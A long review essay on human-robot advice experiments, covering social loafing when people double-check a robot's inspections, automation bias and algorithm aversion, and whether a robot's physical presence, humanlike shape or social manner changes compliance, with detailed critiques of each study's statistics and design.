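An early attempt to produce social loafing with a robot had little success. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, alone and with a human or robotic partner. Working with a partner did not change how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made, but those with the robot tended to report the least effort.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, used a task closer to factory work. They recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

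One group worked alone, while the other double-checked boards that a Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly inspected first. Red marks showed the defects the robot had supposedly found, and the researchers told this group to look for defects it had missed and to remove any incorrect marks. The researchers had scripted the marks, and the arm inspected nothing. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks, but five were left unmarked in the last, for a total of 91 out of 96 (94.8%).

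Participants in both groups watched the arm move over trays of boards before they started, and it kept working in the room while they searched. Those working alone believed it was inspecting a different set of boards. The arm's presence alone therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups.

The robot missed five defects. People who checked after it also missed an average of about 1.7 of these (omission errors), compared with 0.8 for people who worked alone.

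The two groups searched the boards at similar speeds, going from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last, and both uncovered around 90% of the image area. The statistical comparisons of time and area leave out the last block, where the misses occurred, although average search times there were also similar. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much effort they said they had made or how responsible they felt for the task.

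Cymek and colleagues suggest that the participants working with the robot kept uncovering the boards as usual but paid less attention to what they saw, as in the 2012 experiment. This is plausible, but they infer the drop in attention from the missed defects it is meant to explain. They propose measuring mental effort separately by recording brain activity. Until someone does, the result fits the attention model better than it fits social loafing, because no direct measure of effort or responsibility fell.

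People also tend to miss things they rarely find, which could explain the result without a team or a loss of motivation. Cymek calls this the low-prevalence effect in her work on baggage and breast-cancer screening. The students checking after the robot had not come across an unmarked defect for 240 images in a row, while those working alone had been finding about 19 defects per block. The students working alone had more practice at finding defects themselves and more reason to expect another. The red marks may also have drawn the robot group's eyes away from the rest of the board.

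The evidence for the difference itself is modest. The reported p-value of .029 fits the test statistic only if the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .06. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on "human–robot collaboration" and one on "visual inspection", so students apparently chose their own group. Those who signed up for visual inspection may have been more patient or better at inspecting. Results from the first three blocks can't show whether the groups already differed in these ways, because the robot had already marked every defect for one group.

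The robot also stood behind a partition, and participants never interacted with it directly. Cymek and colleagues did not include a group that received the same red marks from ordinary inspection software. Their result may therefore be due to the marks, the idea of a shared task or the robot, and it does not show that a robot causes more loafing than a program would. They chose a robot because they expected a physical partner to have stronger social effects, and they left software alone as a partner to future studies. In Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek named the laboratory setting as the main limitation and called for tests with skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

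Even if the measured loss was real, it was small compared with the benefit of the robot's marks. If participants left the correct marks in place, each pair of human and robot detected about 94 of the 96 defects, while a person working alone detected about 77. If the people checking after the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 95. A manufacturer would accept that loss for scratches on a cheap component, but might not if a single missed soldering fault could start a fire, since the second check is meant to catch what the robot misses.

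### Checking another person's work

Experiments with two human inspectors help show whether working with a robot is any different. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control. When a highly reliable partner had checked the products first and participants could see the verdicts, they checked much less than people working alone and found fewer faulty products. They did not reduce their checking when the verdicts were hidden.

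According to Cymek's later account, the second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task that they alone were responsible for. This seems to fit loafing better than the attention model, in which attention moves from the automated task to competing ones. However, the checkers may already have had the parallel task under control.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the parallel tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated breast X-rays for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. In her first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, inspectors could not see their partner's marks. Neither the first nor the second inspector searched less or found fewer targets than people working alone.

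In her second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped, which left nine unmarked targets in the last block. The results for the two kinds of partner look rather different:

| | Missed by the first checker | Found by people checking second | Found by people working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
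| Robot checked first (Cymek and colleagues) | 5 | 3.30 (66%) | 4.23 (85%) |
| Person supposedly checked first (Cymek) | 9 | 3.05 (34%) | 3.21 (36%) |

The difference between second checkers and solo workers was not significant with a human partner. The time they spent on each image also did not differ significantly (7.0 seconds for second checkers and 7.6 for solo workers). First checkers, who knew that someone would see their marks, took 8.9 seconds, significantly longer than second checkers.

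These results don't show that people loaf behind robots but not behind colleagues. The robot still marked 19 of the 24 defects in its last block, so its five misses were easy to overlook. The human partner suddenly marked nothing for 80 images, and Cymek thinks this is probably why second checkers searched as large an area as before in that block while the other groups searched less. The task with the human partner was also much harder. Solo workers found little more than a third of the targets, so there was less room for a decline. That experiment also had about 19 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

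Cymek found hints that the second checkers had changed their approach on purpose. They agreed less strongly than first checkers that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also raised fewer false alarms than solo workers (0.4 per person compared with 1.6). She suggests they may have adopted a "quick-check mentality". If people loaf deliberately, an employer can ask them why and change the arrangement. That would be harder if they believed they were trying as hard as ever, as the students who worked with the robot did.

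People seem to respond more to what they learn about a partner than to what they are told. Conte and Jacobs (1997) found that people who proofread a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable reader did not. Bertović (2016) told some inspectors of copper components that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors detected as many of the remaining flaws as inspectors who were told nothing about the partner's experience.

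Doubts about a partner can even make people do too much. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people with an AI teammate operated their controls more often than people in all-human teams, and their teams performed worse. The researchers think the people with an AI teammate were overcompensating for what they saw as its shortcomings.

Adding a second employee to watch the robot may not help much. Cymek describes two flight-simulator studies in which crews of two detected no more autopilot failures than pilots working alone. In another experiment, on a simulated chemical plant, each member of a two-person team cross-checked the automation less than a person working alone did, and the pair together did no more checking than one person.

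### Predictions that differ from the ability view

The two views disagree about several moderators, so experimenters could test them against each other.

| Condition | If employees check less because the robot shares the work | If employees defer because the robot seems more able |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks compete for attention | More automation bias | Little change |
| The employee alone answers for missed errors | Less | Little change |
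| She learns that she is the better judge | Little change while the robot still catches most errors | Less |
| She sees the robot's verdict only after making her own check | Less | Little change if she can still revise her answer |
| The task itself becomes harder | Less loafing, but possibly less attention to spare | More |

Loafing and the ability view predict opposite effects of task difficulty. People loaf more on simple tasks, where their contributions duplicate one another, than on difficult ones, where they feel that their own contribution matters. The attention model complicates the comparison, because a hard task can also use up the attention that checking requires. An experiment would therefore have to vary the difficulty of the judgement separately from the number of other jobs the employee has.

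The attention model and the shared-work view both suggest that a more reliable robot should strengthen automation bias. A long run of correct advice should reduce checking according to the attention model, and it also gives people reason to think the robot is more capable. In the Darmstadt online experiment, however, a more reliable robot weakened automation bias, which is a problem for both views.

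It is also unclear how a robot's visibility affects loafing. Cymek and colleagues assumed that a physical partner would encourage it. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied pairs discussing a question with an on-screen AI agent. Participants with strong preferences about the topic reported less loafing when the interface placed the agent at a "roundtable" than when it gave the agent a more marginal place. The effect did not appear among other participants, and the finding relies on self-reports, but it suggests that a prominent partner might keep people involved.

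Inattention and loafing explain little of the bias once an employee has properly made her own assessment. The pathologists who gave up correct estimates for the AI's had already examined the images and settled on an answer, so the AI could not have saved them that work.

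## The view that staff weigh robot advice well or use it too little

On a third view of automation bias, people who know their job usually recognise bad advice, and when they misjudge a machine, they are at least as likely to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. The pathologists who worked with an AI system seldom abandoned a correct estimate to follow its advice, and on this view employers should expect the same of their own staff. If so, a company should worry less about teaching staff to doubt a robot and more about getting them to use it.

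### Nurses and doctors on a simulated labour ward

The best evidence for this view from an actual robot comes from *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which tested 24 nurses and doctors in a computer simulation of a labour ward. A hospital quality-improvement project had developed the simulation for training. Each participant played the resource nurse, who assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms.

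Each participant played four ten-minute rounds. In two, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, interrupted with recommendations and gestured as it spoke. In the other two, the computer gave the advice. Both advisers used the same synthetic male voice, and their advice also appeared as text on the screen. Participants clicked a button to accept or reject each recommendation.

The researchers produced good advice with an algorithm trained on more than 3,000 decisions that seven other resource nurses had made in the simulation. They used the options it ranked lowest as bad advice. Participants had two rounds of good advice and two of bad, in either order, and the researchers did not tell them which was which.

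Gombolay and colleagues first define a "Type I" error as accepting poor advice, but in their table of rates they use the same label for rejecting good advice. The raw counts are a safer guide:

| | Robot | Computer voice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice accepted (over-reliance) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Good advice rejected (under-reliance) | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |

Neither difference between the robot and the computer was statistically significant (p = .34 for bad advice and .24 for good). Across both advisers, staff accepted 47 bad recommendations and rejected 47 good ones, out of just over 400 of each. In the ship experiment, by contrast, people accepted most of the aid's wrong suggestions.

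The staff liked the robot better than the computer but did not follow its advice significantly more. They found the robot more sociable and could more easily imagine it as a friend. Their trust in the two was almost the same (4.22 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer on a seven-point scale). It depended heavily on the quality of the advice, averaging 5.17 when the advice was good and 3.22 when it was bad.

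These results are hard to reconcile with either of the other views. Participants were running a ward while the robot advised them, so the attention model would predict that they accepted a good deal of bad advice. The results fit the ability view only if experienced staff did not feel inferior to the robot, and nobody measured whether they did.

### What happened when the advice changed

The quality of each participant's advice changed once, between the second and third rounds. Gombolay and colleagues compared error rates on either side of the change:

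| | Second round, before any change | Third round, just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's bad advice accepted | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) |
| Robot's bad advice accepted | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 7 of 49 (14.3%) |
| Computer's good advice rejected | 7 of 57 (12.3%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) |
| Robot's good advice rejected | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) |

The two figures in each row come from different people. Those who received bad advice in the second round had also received it in the first, while those who received it in the third had received good advice in the first two.

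Staff who had just received good advice accepted 11 percentage points more of the computer's bad advice, a rise the researchers report as significant (p = .036). For the robot, the rise was under 5 points and not significant. The researchers conclude that the robot's physical presence helped people respond appropriately after the quality of the advice changed.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. The p-value of .036 is from a one-sided test, although the researchers used two-sided tests for the overall rates. A two-sided test here would give about .07. Also, a significant rise with one adviser and a non-significant rise with the other do not show that the rises differ. The gap between the two rises is about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. For good advice, the gap is in the opposite direction, since rejections rose by 8.6 points with the robot and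 5.7 with the computer.

Gombolay and colleagues also averaged the participants' individual error rates. On that measure, errors just after a change were highest with the computer, for both good and bad advice (p = .002 for each). But in the raw counts for that round, staff made 18 errors in 101 responses to the computer and 14 in 105 responses to the robot, so the claim that the robot helped depends on a difference of about four errors.

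Each cell in the table contains around 50 answers from only about six participants, but the tests on these counts treat every answer as independent. A nurse who accepts everything therefore counts as eight or nine separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. With m = 8.5 and a modest ρ of 0.1, 51 answers carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. The problem is less serious for the overall comparison between robot and computer, because the same 24 people responded to both.

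### How hard the bad advice was to spot

Some of the bad advice was impossible to carry out, such as moving a patient into an occupied room, and a nurse needs little judgement to reject it. The rest was feasible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage after an operation. The researchers chose between the two kinds at random. If half of the robot's bad recommendations were impossible and staff rejected all of those, they would have accepted 26 of the 102 feasible ones, an over-reliance rate of 25% rather than 13%.

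Bad advice also came in unbroken runs, so a participant who noticed a few bad recommendations could start rejecting all of them. Participants seem to have learned to do this, since they accepted 30 of 199 bad recommendations (15%) in their first round of bad advice but only 17 of 219 (8%) in their second, even though the second round's advice came from the other adviser. Practice with the simulation may explain part of the drop. A robot at work would more likely give one bad recommendation among twenty good ones, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that people may miss such a rare error.

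Even the overall comparison doesn't rule out that the robot increased over-reliance. The over-reliance rate was 2.9 points higher with the robot than with the computer, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +9 points, so the true rate with the robot could be nearly double the rate with the computer. Gombolay and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They report that one of the two error rates passed, but they switch labels, so it is unclear whether they mean over-reliance or under-reliance.

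The researchers suggest that experts may be less susceptible to a robot's influence than novices. But they tested no novices, so they cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of obvious errors. No one played a round without advice, so it is also unclear how many of the 47 bad decisions the staff would have made anyway.

Gombolay, Yang and colleagues' *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016) reports the same conclusions, but it is not an independent replication, because the 17 participants in that conference paper are among the 24 in the journal article. Aldebaran, which made the Nao, was one of the funders.

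### Three hours on a real ward

After the experiment, Gombolay and colleagues took the robot to a working labour ward. They first had to solve several practical problems, including how the robot would read the ward's records. In the simulation it had received the state of every bed as data, but the ward kept handwritten records on a whiteboard. The robot photographed the board, and software tried to read each cell. In validation tests the software correctly identified about 84% of handwritten names from a list of 15, so on the ward it only suggested what each entry said, and a person confirmed it.

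Staff pressed a button on a laptop and asked a question, such as where to move the patient in a particular room. The software matched the question to a list of templates, and the robot spoke its recommendation. A doctor, a resource nurse and a labour nurse used it over three hours. The robot answered seven of their ten questions, but background noise prevented it from answering the other three.

The doctor thought the robot could spread work more evenly among nurses, and both nurses thought it could help teach newcomers. This is evidence that such a system can work on a ward for an afternoon. It does not show whether staff were prone to automation bias, because the researchers did not plant wrong answers or record how often staff followed the right ones. Staff also had to ask for advice, whereas the robot in the simulation volunteered it. People who choose when to ask for advice may weigh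 it differently from people who are interrupted with it.

### Abandoning a machine after it makes a mistake

The labour-ward staff made the two kinds of error equally often. Other researchers argue that people typically use machines too little. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 206 to 1,036 participants each.

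In three of them, participants in a university laboratory predicted how successful real business-school applicants had gone on to be, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. In the first experiment, 361 people were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the model's results for 15 applicants, another made predictions and saw their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten new applicants. The bonus was $1 for each prediction close enough to the truth.

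Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own judgment. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among the others. Their own mistakes were larger than the model's, but seeing them did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

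Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants chose between the model and another person, so vanity cannot fully explain it. They also found it in a task where the model's advantage was much greater. Participants recruited online ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was about twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better overall, but even they were generally less inclined to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform.

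The model lost some of its appeal because people had expected too much of it. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly. Those who had seen its results guessed about 15, so their loss of confidence made their view of the model more accurate. They failed to correct their opinion of themselves to the same degree, and still expected to get nine states exactly right, when people typically got about two.

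"Aversion" can also suggest a stronger reaction than the figures show. In that experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing the model's errors reduced support for it, but most still chose it.

Some of the extra caution towards machines may be reasonable. A person who gives bad advice once may have been tired, while a software error may recur whenever the same circumstances arise. Dietvorst's participants also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes. If a robot has a specific fault, an employee might be right to stop following it in similar cases after one failure. But the participants who had watched the model beat them over ten or fifteen predictions had much better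 evidence than a single error, so this reasoning does not excuse them.

The experiments are more about whether people adopt a model than whether they rely on it too much. Participants had to decide in advance whether to let the model make all their paid predictions or make them all themselves. They could not consider the model's suggestions one at a time, as an employee can with a robot's advice.

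Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, used a situation closer to ordinary advice. Their participants forecast the scheduling of hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task, with help from either a computer system or a person described as experienced in managing operating rooms. Overall, participants used the human's advice no more than the computer's. But after a bad recommendation, their use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than their use of the human's.

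The International Communication Association's press release about the experiment, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), overstated this result by claiming that participants stopped using the computer's advice altogether. The experiment found only a larger drop in use, so participants may still have followed much of what the computer recommended.

Prahl's dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018), includes that experiment and two more. Participants judged a machine even more harshly after bad advice if it had replaced a human adviser. A robot that takes over a colleague's advisory role would start in the same position.

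None of these experiments used a robot, and people may be more lenient with a robot than with a forecasting model. Gombolay and colleagues thought participants had been more lenient with the Nao robot than with a computer, because on three of their 37 questions, participants' opinions changed less with advice quality for the robot. But about two of 37 questions would cross the usual significance threshold by chance.

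### Preferring advice from an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, so people do not generally start out averse to such advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and could then revise their guess. Participants read one of two true descriptions of the advice, either that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's estimates or that it was the average of those estimates.

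The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. The advice was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. They described the attraction experiment to other researchers, who predicted the opposite result.

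Logg and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with Dietvorst's than the names "algorithm appreciation" and "algorithm aversion" suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also chose its forecasts more often than their own. People seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

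Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and someone else's. National-security professionals used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. This is one of several findings on expertise that complicate the view that staff judge advice well.

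A preference for algorithms also does not mean over-reliance. The advice, 163 pounds, was the average of 415 people's guesses. If a participant's own guess is about as good as any one of theirs, she should treat it as one guess among 416 and adopt the advice almost entirely, for a weight of advice close to 1. At 0.45, she moves less than halfway from her own guess to the advice. The group that "appreciated" the algorithm therefore still used it too little, although participants had some excuse for holding back because they did not know how many people had contributed.

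### Who makes the final decision

Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on how people interact with machines and proposed an explanation for why some find aversion and others find automation bias. They suggested that people resist letting a machine decide for them but readily accept its help, sometimes too readily, when they keep the final say. Most experiments that find aversion ask people to choose between a human and a machine as the decision-maker, while those that find automation bias usually give people a machine's support for decisions they make themselves.

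Several findings fit this view. Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. In medical experiments that Chugunova and Sele describe, resistance to an AI system disappeared when researchers presented it as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one.

If they are right, the third view is too optimistic about robotic advisers. Employees with a robotic adviser keep the final say, and that is when people tend to rely on machines too much. Aversion would then mainly affect whether a company or its staff agree to have the robot at all.

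Authority over the decision cannot explain everything. Prahl and Van Swol's participants kept the final say, yet after a bad recommendation they reduced their use of a machine's advice more sharply than a person's. Chugunova and Sele also cite an observational study of a clothing retailer, whose managers tended to reject a computer system's advice on markdowns even though the system was there to support them. The managers may sometimes have known something that the system didn't, so their rejections were not necessarily under-reliance. Chugunova and Sele call their explanation based on authority a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies.

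Their review also predates advisers based on large language models. Later reviews of automation bias, such as Romeo and Conti's, do not show which error is more common, because their selection rules exclude much of the evidence on people who ignore good advice.

### How one workforce can make both mistakes

An employee who cannot tell good advice from bad will both over-rely and under-rely on a robot. Suppose she accepts 90% of its recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. She then accepts 90% of the bad recommendations, which is over-reliance, and rejects 10% of the good ones, which is under-reliance. If the robot is right in 90 cases out of 100, she makes nine errors of each kind.

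Now her employer warns her that the robot makes mistakes, and she accepts only 60% of its advice. She accepts six bad recommendations instead of nine, but she also rejects 36 good ones. The warning reduces automation bias but more than doubles her total errors, from 18 to 42. She can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at recognising which recommendations are wrong.

A simple measure of how well people weigh advice is how much more often they accept good advice than bad. For the robot on the simulated labour ward, the difference was 78 percentage points (90.4% for good advice and 12.7% for bad). In the ship experiment it was about 18 points (89% and 71%). The two groups differed in expertise, but the tasks differed as well. A nurse could see that a room was occupied, while someone watching the ships had only a few ambiguous movements to judge from.

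The ship experiment also shows that the over-reliance rate can be high without over-reliance being the more frequent error. Participants agreed with the aid as often as it was right, so the number of bad suggestions they accepted equaled the number of good ones they rejected, about nine of each in 100 trials. The over-reliance rate was far higher only because it is a share of the wrong suggestions, which were much rarer than the right ones. When the two errors are equally frequent, which one costs the company more depends on their consequences.

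Averages can also combine employees who rely on the robot too much with employees who rely on it too little. If half the staff in a warehouse accept nearly everything the robot recommends and the rest accept almost nothing, training everyone to be more sceptical would help the first half but make the others even less likely to take good advice.

The same person can also rely on a robot too much at one time and too little at another. A supervisor who never hears that pallets went out in the wrong order has no reason to stop trusting the robot. If a customer then complains, she may start to overrule it even when it is right. Dietvorst's participants learned the correct answer after every practice prediction, so they could see when the model was wrong. Many employees get such feedback late or not at all.

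An employer could reduce that swing by showing staff the robot's long-run accuracy next to their own. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) examined how people choose between human and algorithmic forecasts. In one of its experiments, guidance about the accuracy of each could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's choices. The supervisor would then see the robot's record over several hundred pallets before deciding how much weight to give one complaint.

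## Whether a physical, humanlike robot is followed more than a screen

Unlike the computer voice, the Nao robot on the simulated labour ward stood in the room, had a head and arms, and gestured as it spoke. Staff accepted about as much bad advice from the robot as from the voice. Even if the difference had been large, the researchers could not have known which of these features mattered.

Physical presence means that the machine is in the room with the employee. Humanlike appearance means that it has human physical features, such as a face or a pair of arms. Social manner is how it behaves towards the employee, such as whether it greets her, reacts to her decisions or sounds pleased when she agrees. Any of these can occur without the others. An industrial arm is present but doesn't look human, and a chatbot can be friendly without a face or a body.

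On the ability view, a robot's physical presence, human face and manner should each matter only if they make it seem better at the task. A confident manner might do that, but a human face might make a robot seem worse at calculation. If employees check less because the robot shares the work, presence should matter most, since they can see a partner working, although a robot that moves and talks might also keep their attention on the task. If employees weigh advice well, none of the three should make much difference, because none of them changes whether the advice is right. If employees comply out of politeness, all three should increase compliance, because it is harder to refuse a robot that is physically present, has a face and is friendly.

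### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the effect of a robot's physical presence on 135 undergraduates. Each sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations with the help of RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall with an expressive projected face. The robot stood two metres away from 66 of the students, while the other 69 saw it projected at the same height on a screen.

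At each destination, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student said which symbol it had carried and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. After the robot agreed or disagreed, she answered again, rated her confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers had shown students pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take it seriously.

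The robot told students that it could process such images but could also make mistakes. In fact, it did not process the images and disagreed with half of each student's answers, regardless of whether they were right. Its opinion was therefore no evidence of the correct answer, and any switch towards it was unwarranted. Students never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

Students switched to the robot's answer 58.3% of the time when it disagreed with them, and changed their minds only 1.2% of the time when it agreed. After a disagreement, they also went against their own first judgement in 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance.

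The 58.3% is not an over-reliance rate, because some of the switches happened to correct a mistake. The published figures allow an estimate of that rate, though. Let a be the share of right answers that students gave up when the robot disagreed, and b the share of wrong answers that they gave up. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as overall, then

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583 (all switches)

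0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538 (right answers after the advice)

Solving these gives a = 0.53 and b = 0.72, so students accepted about 53% of the robot's wrong advice and 72% of its right advice. The 19-percentage-point gap is close to the 18 points in the ship experiment, where the adviser was a yellow mark on a screen.

Holbrook and colleagues found that the robot's physical presence had no significant effect on switching, decisions to fire or confidence. Their experiment could have missed a modest effect. Each student faced six disagreements, and if one person's answers correlate at about 0.2, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly 10 points either way. A robot in the room might therefore raise switching by several points, but people clearly defer even to a projected one.

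Presence did slightly raise students' rating of the robot's intelligence, from 3.86 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Students who thought the robot more intelligent also switched more often, as the ability view predicts. If presence affects decisions only through this belief, the increase was probably too small to detectably change decisions.

Students mainly changed answers they were unsure of. Their initial confidence averaged 49 when they later switched to the robot's answer and 66 when they kept their own. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards (48), so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced that it was right. Confidence fell by about 9 points when students kept an answer the robot disagreed with, and rose by 16 when the robot agreed with them.

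It is less clear that the students were foolish. The researchers suggest that people might have recognised a faulty robot because it disagreed with them half the time. Two judges who make independent mistakes disagree that often only if at least one of them is guessing, but a student with a confidence of 55 could easily have thought that she was the one guessing. The pattern was also hard to notice, since a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about four times in 12, compared with the actual six. The only other evidence against the advice was the student's memory of a photograph she had seen for two-thirds of a second, which is much weaker evidence than a gauge or a label.

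### Removing the human shape

In the second experiment, 423 adults in the United States (average age 42) did the same drone task online. Every robot was on a screen, so the experiment compared only the robots' appearance and manner.

| Robot on the screen | Humanlike body | Spoke and reacted during the task | Switches after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Humanoid | Yes | Yes | 67.9% |
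| Interactive Nonhumanoid | No | Yes | 68.9% |
| Nonhumanoid | No | No, it used a text box | 65.1% |

A humanlike body made no apparent difference once the robot could talk, since participants switched slightly more often for the talking machine without one. Speech and reactions raised switching by about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points for groups of this size, on the same assumption as before. Holbrook and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant effect for both talking robots. Their test compared how much each robot's disagreement, relative to its agreement, changed people's behaviour. Almost nobody switched after agreement, so a few unusual answers in those cases could have affected the result.

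The reported drop in accuracy, from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robots disagreed, is also puzzling. If participants had given up right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been right. The researchers say participants gave up right answers less often, so accuracy should have been above 45%, unless first answers were unusually accurate on those trials.

The confidence ratings hint at social pressure. Participants who kept their own answer when the humanoid disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 with the text box. Those who switched to the humanoid's answer gained only 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 with the text box. The humanoid seems to have made disagreement less comfortable without making its answers more convincing.

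This experiment also provides the comparison missing from the Darmstadt abstracts. Participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and the larger the gap in the robot's favour, the more they switched. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect self-justification. Still, the result supports the ability view fairly directly, and the robots had no physical body.

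### What drones can tell an office manager

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting, and it resembles office work even less. The task is most relevant to decisions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a job applicant seemed evasive in an unrecorded interview. For these decisions, an employer should not assume that replacing a robot with a screen will make staff more independent.

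The switching rates themselves do not apply to workplaces. An employee can usually reopen the file or read the label, and may have to answer to a manager for mistakes. The participants knew that nobody would really die. They also spent one short session with a robot whose advice was no better than chance, and a company that measured its accuracy would not keep such a robot for long.

Employees may also learn how earlier decisions turned out. When participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* received the correct answer after every question, they adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy over a few rounds, though not completely. The paper suggests that feedback this prompt and clear may be rare in ordinary life. Employees may get it sooner when a robot recommends which pallet to ship than when it recommends whom to hire.

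### Robots that ask for more practice

The robot coaches in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Haring and colleagues (2021), had some authority over people, whereas Holbrook's robots gave an opinion. People practised finding hostile vehicles in radar images. When they asked to stop, the coach urged them up to four times to continue, in increasingly insistent language adapted from Milgram's obedience experiments. The researchers measured how long people carried on after first asking to stop.

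The first study compared a human coach, a Nao and a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner with a camera on top). Each coach appeared either in the room or on live video. The second study tested Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, with every coach in the room. All the robots had the same synthetic voice and the same lines, so they looked different but behaved in nearly the same way.

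| Coach | Extra practice, 60 civilians | Extra practice, 91 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | not included | 7.8 minutes |

People practised about two to three and a half times as long for the human as for any of the robots. Among the robots, neither a humanlike shape nor a large body increased compliance. People complied with the vacuum cleaner at least as much as with the two humanoids.

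The coach's physical presence had a weak effect. Civilians practised for an average of 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 when it was on video. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .054), but became significant (p = .047) after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand. The number of images the civilians inspected did not differ significantly. These averages also include the human coach, and each combination of coach and setting had only ten people, so the extra minutes may be due more to the human coach's presence than to a robot's.

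Doing extra practice is quite different from accepting wrong advice. The coach's request did conflict with the scores on the screen, which were always just above the pass mark. But a participant could believe she had practiced enough and still continue out of obedience or a wish to improve.

A robot's physical presence may matter more when it makes a request than when it offers a judgement. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow a robot's odd suggestion, such as throwing books in the trash, when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. Refusing a request face to face is awkward, but a person who doubts her memory of a photograph has a reason to defer to the robot's judgement whether or not it is in the room.

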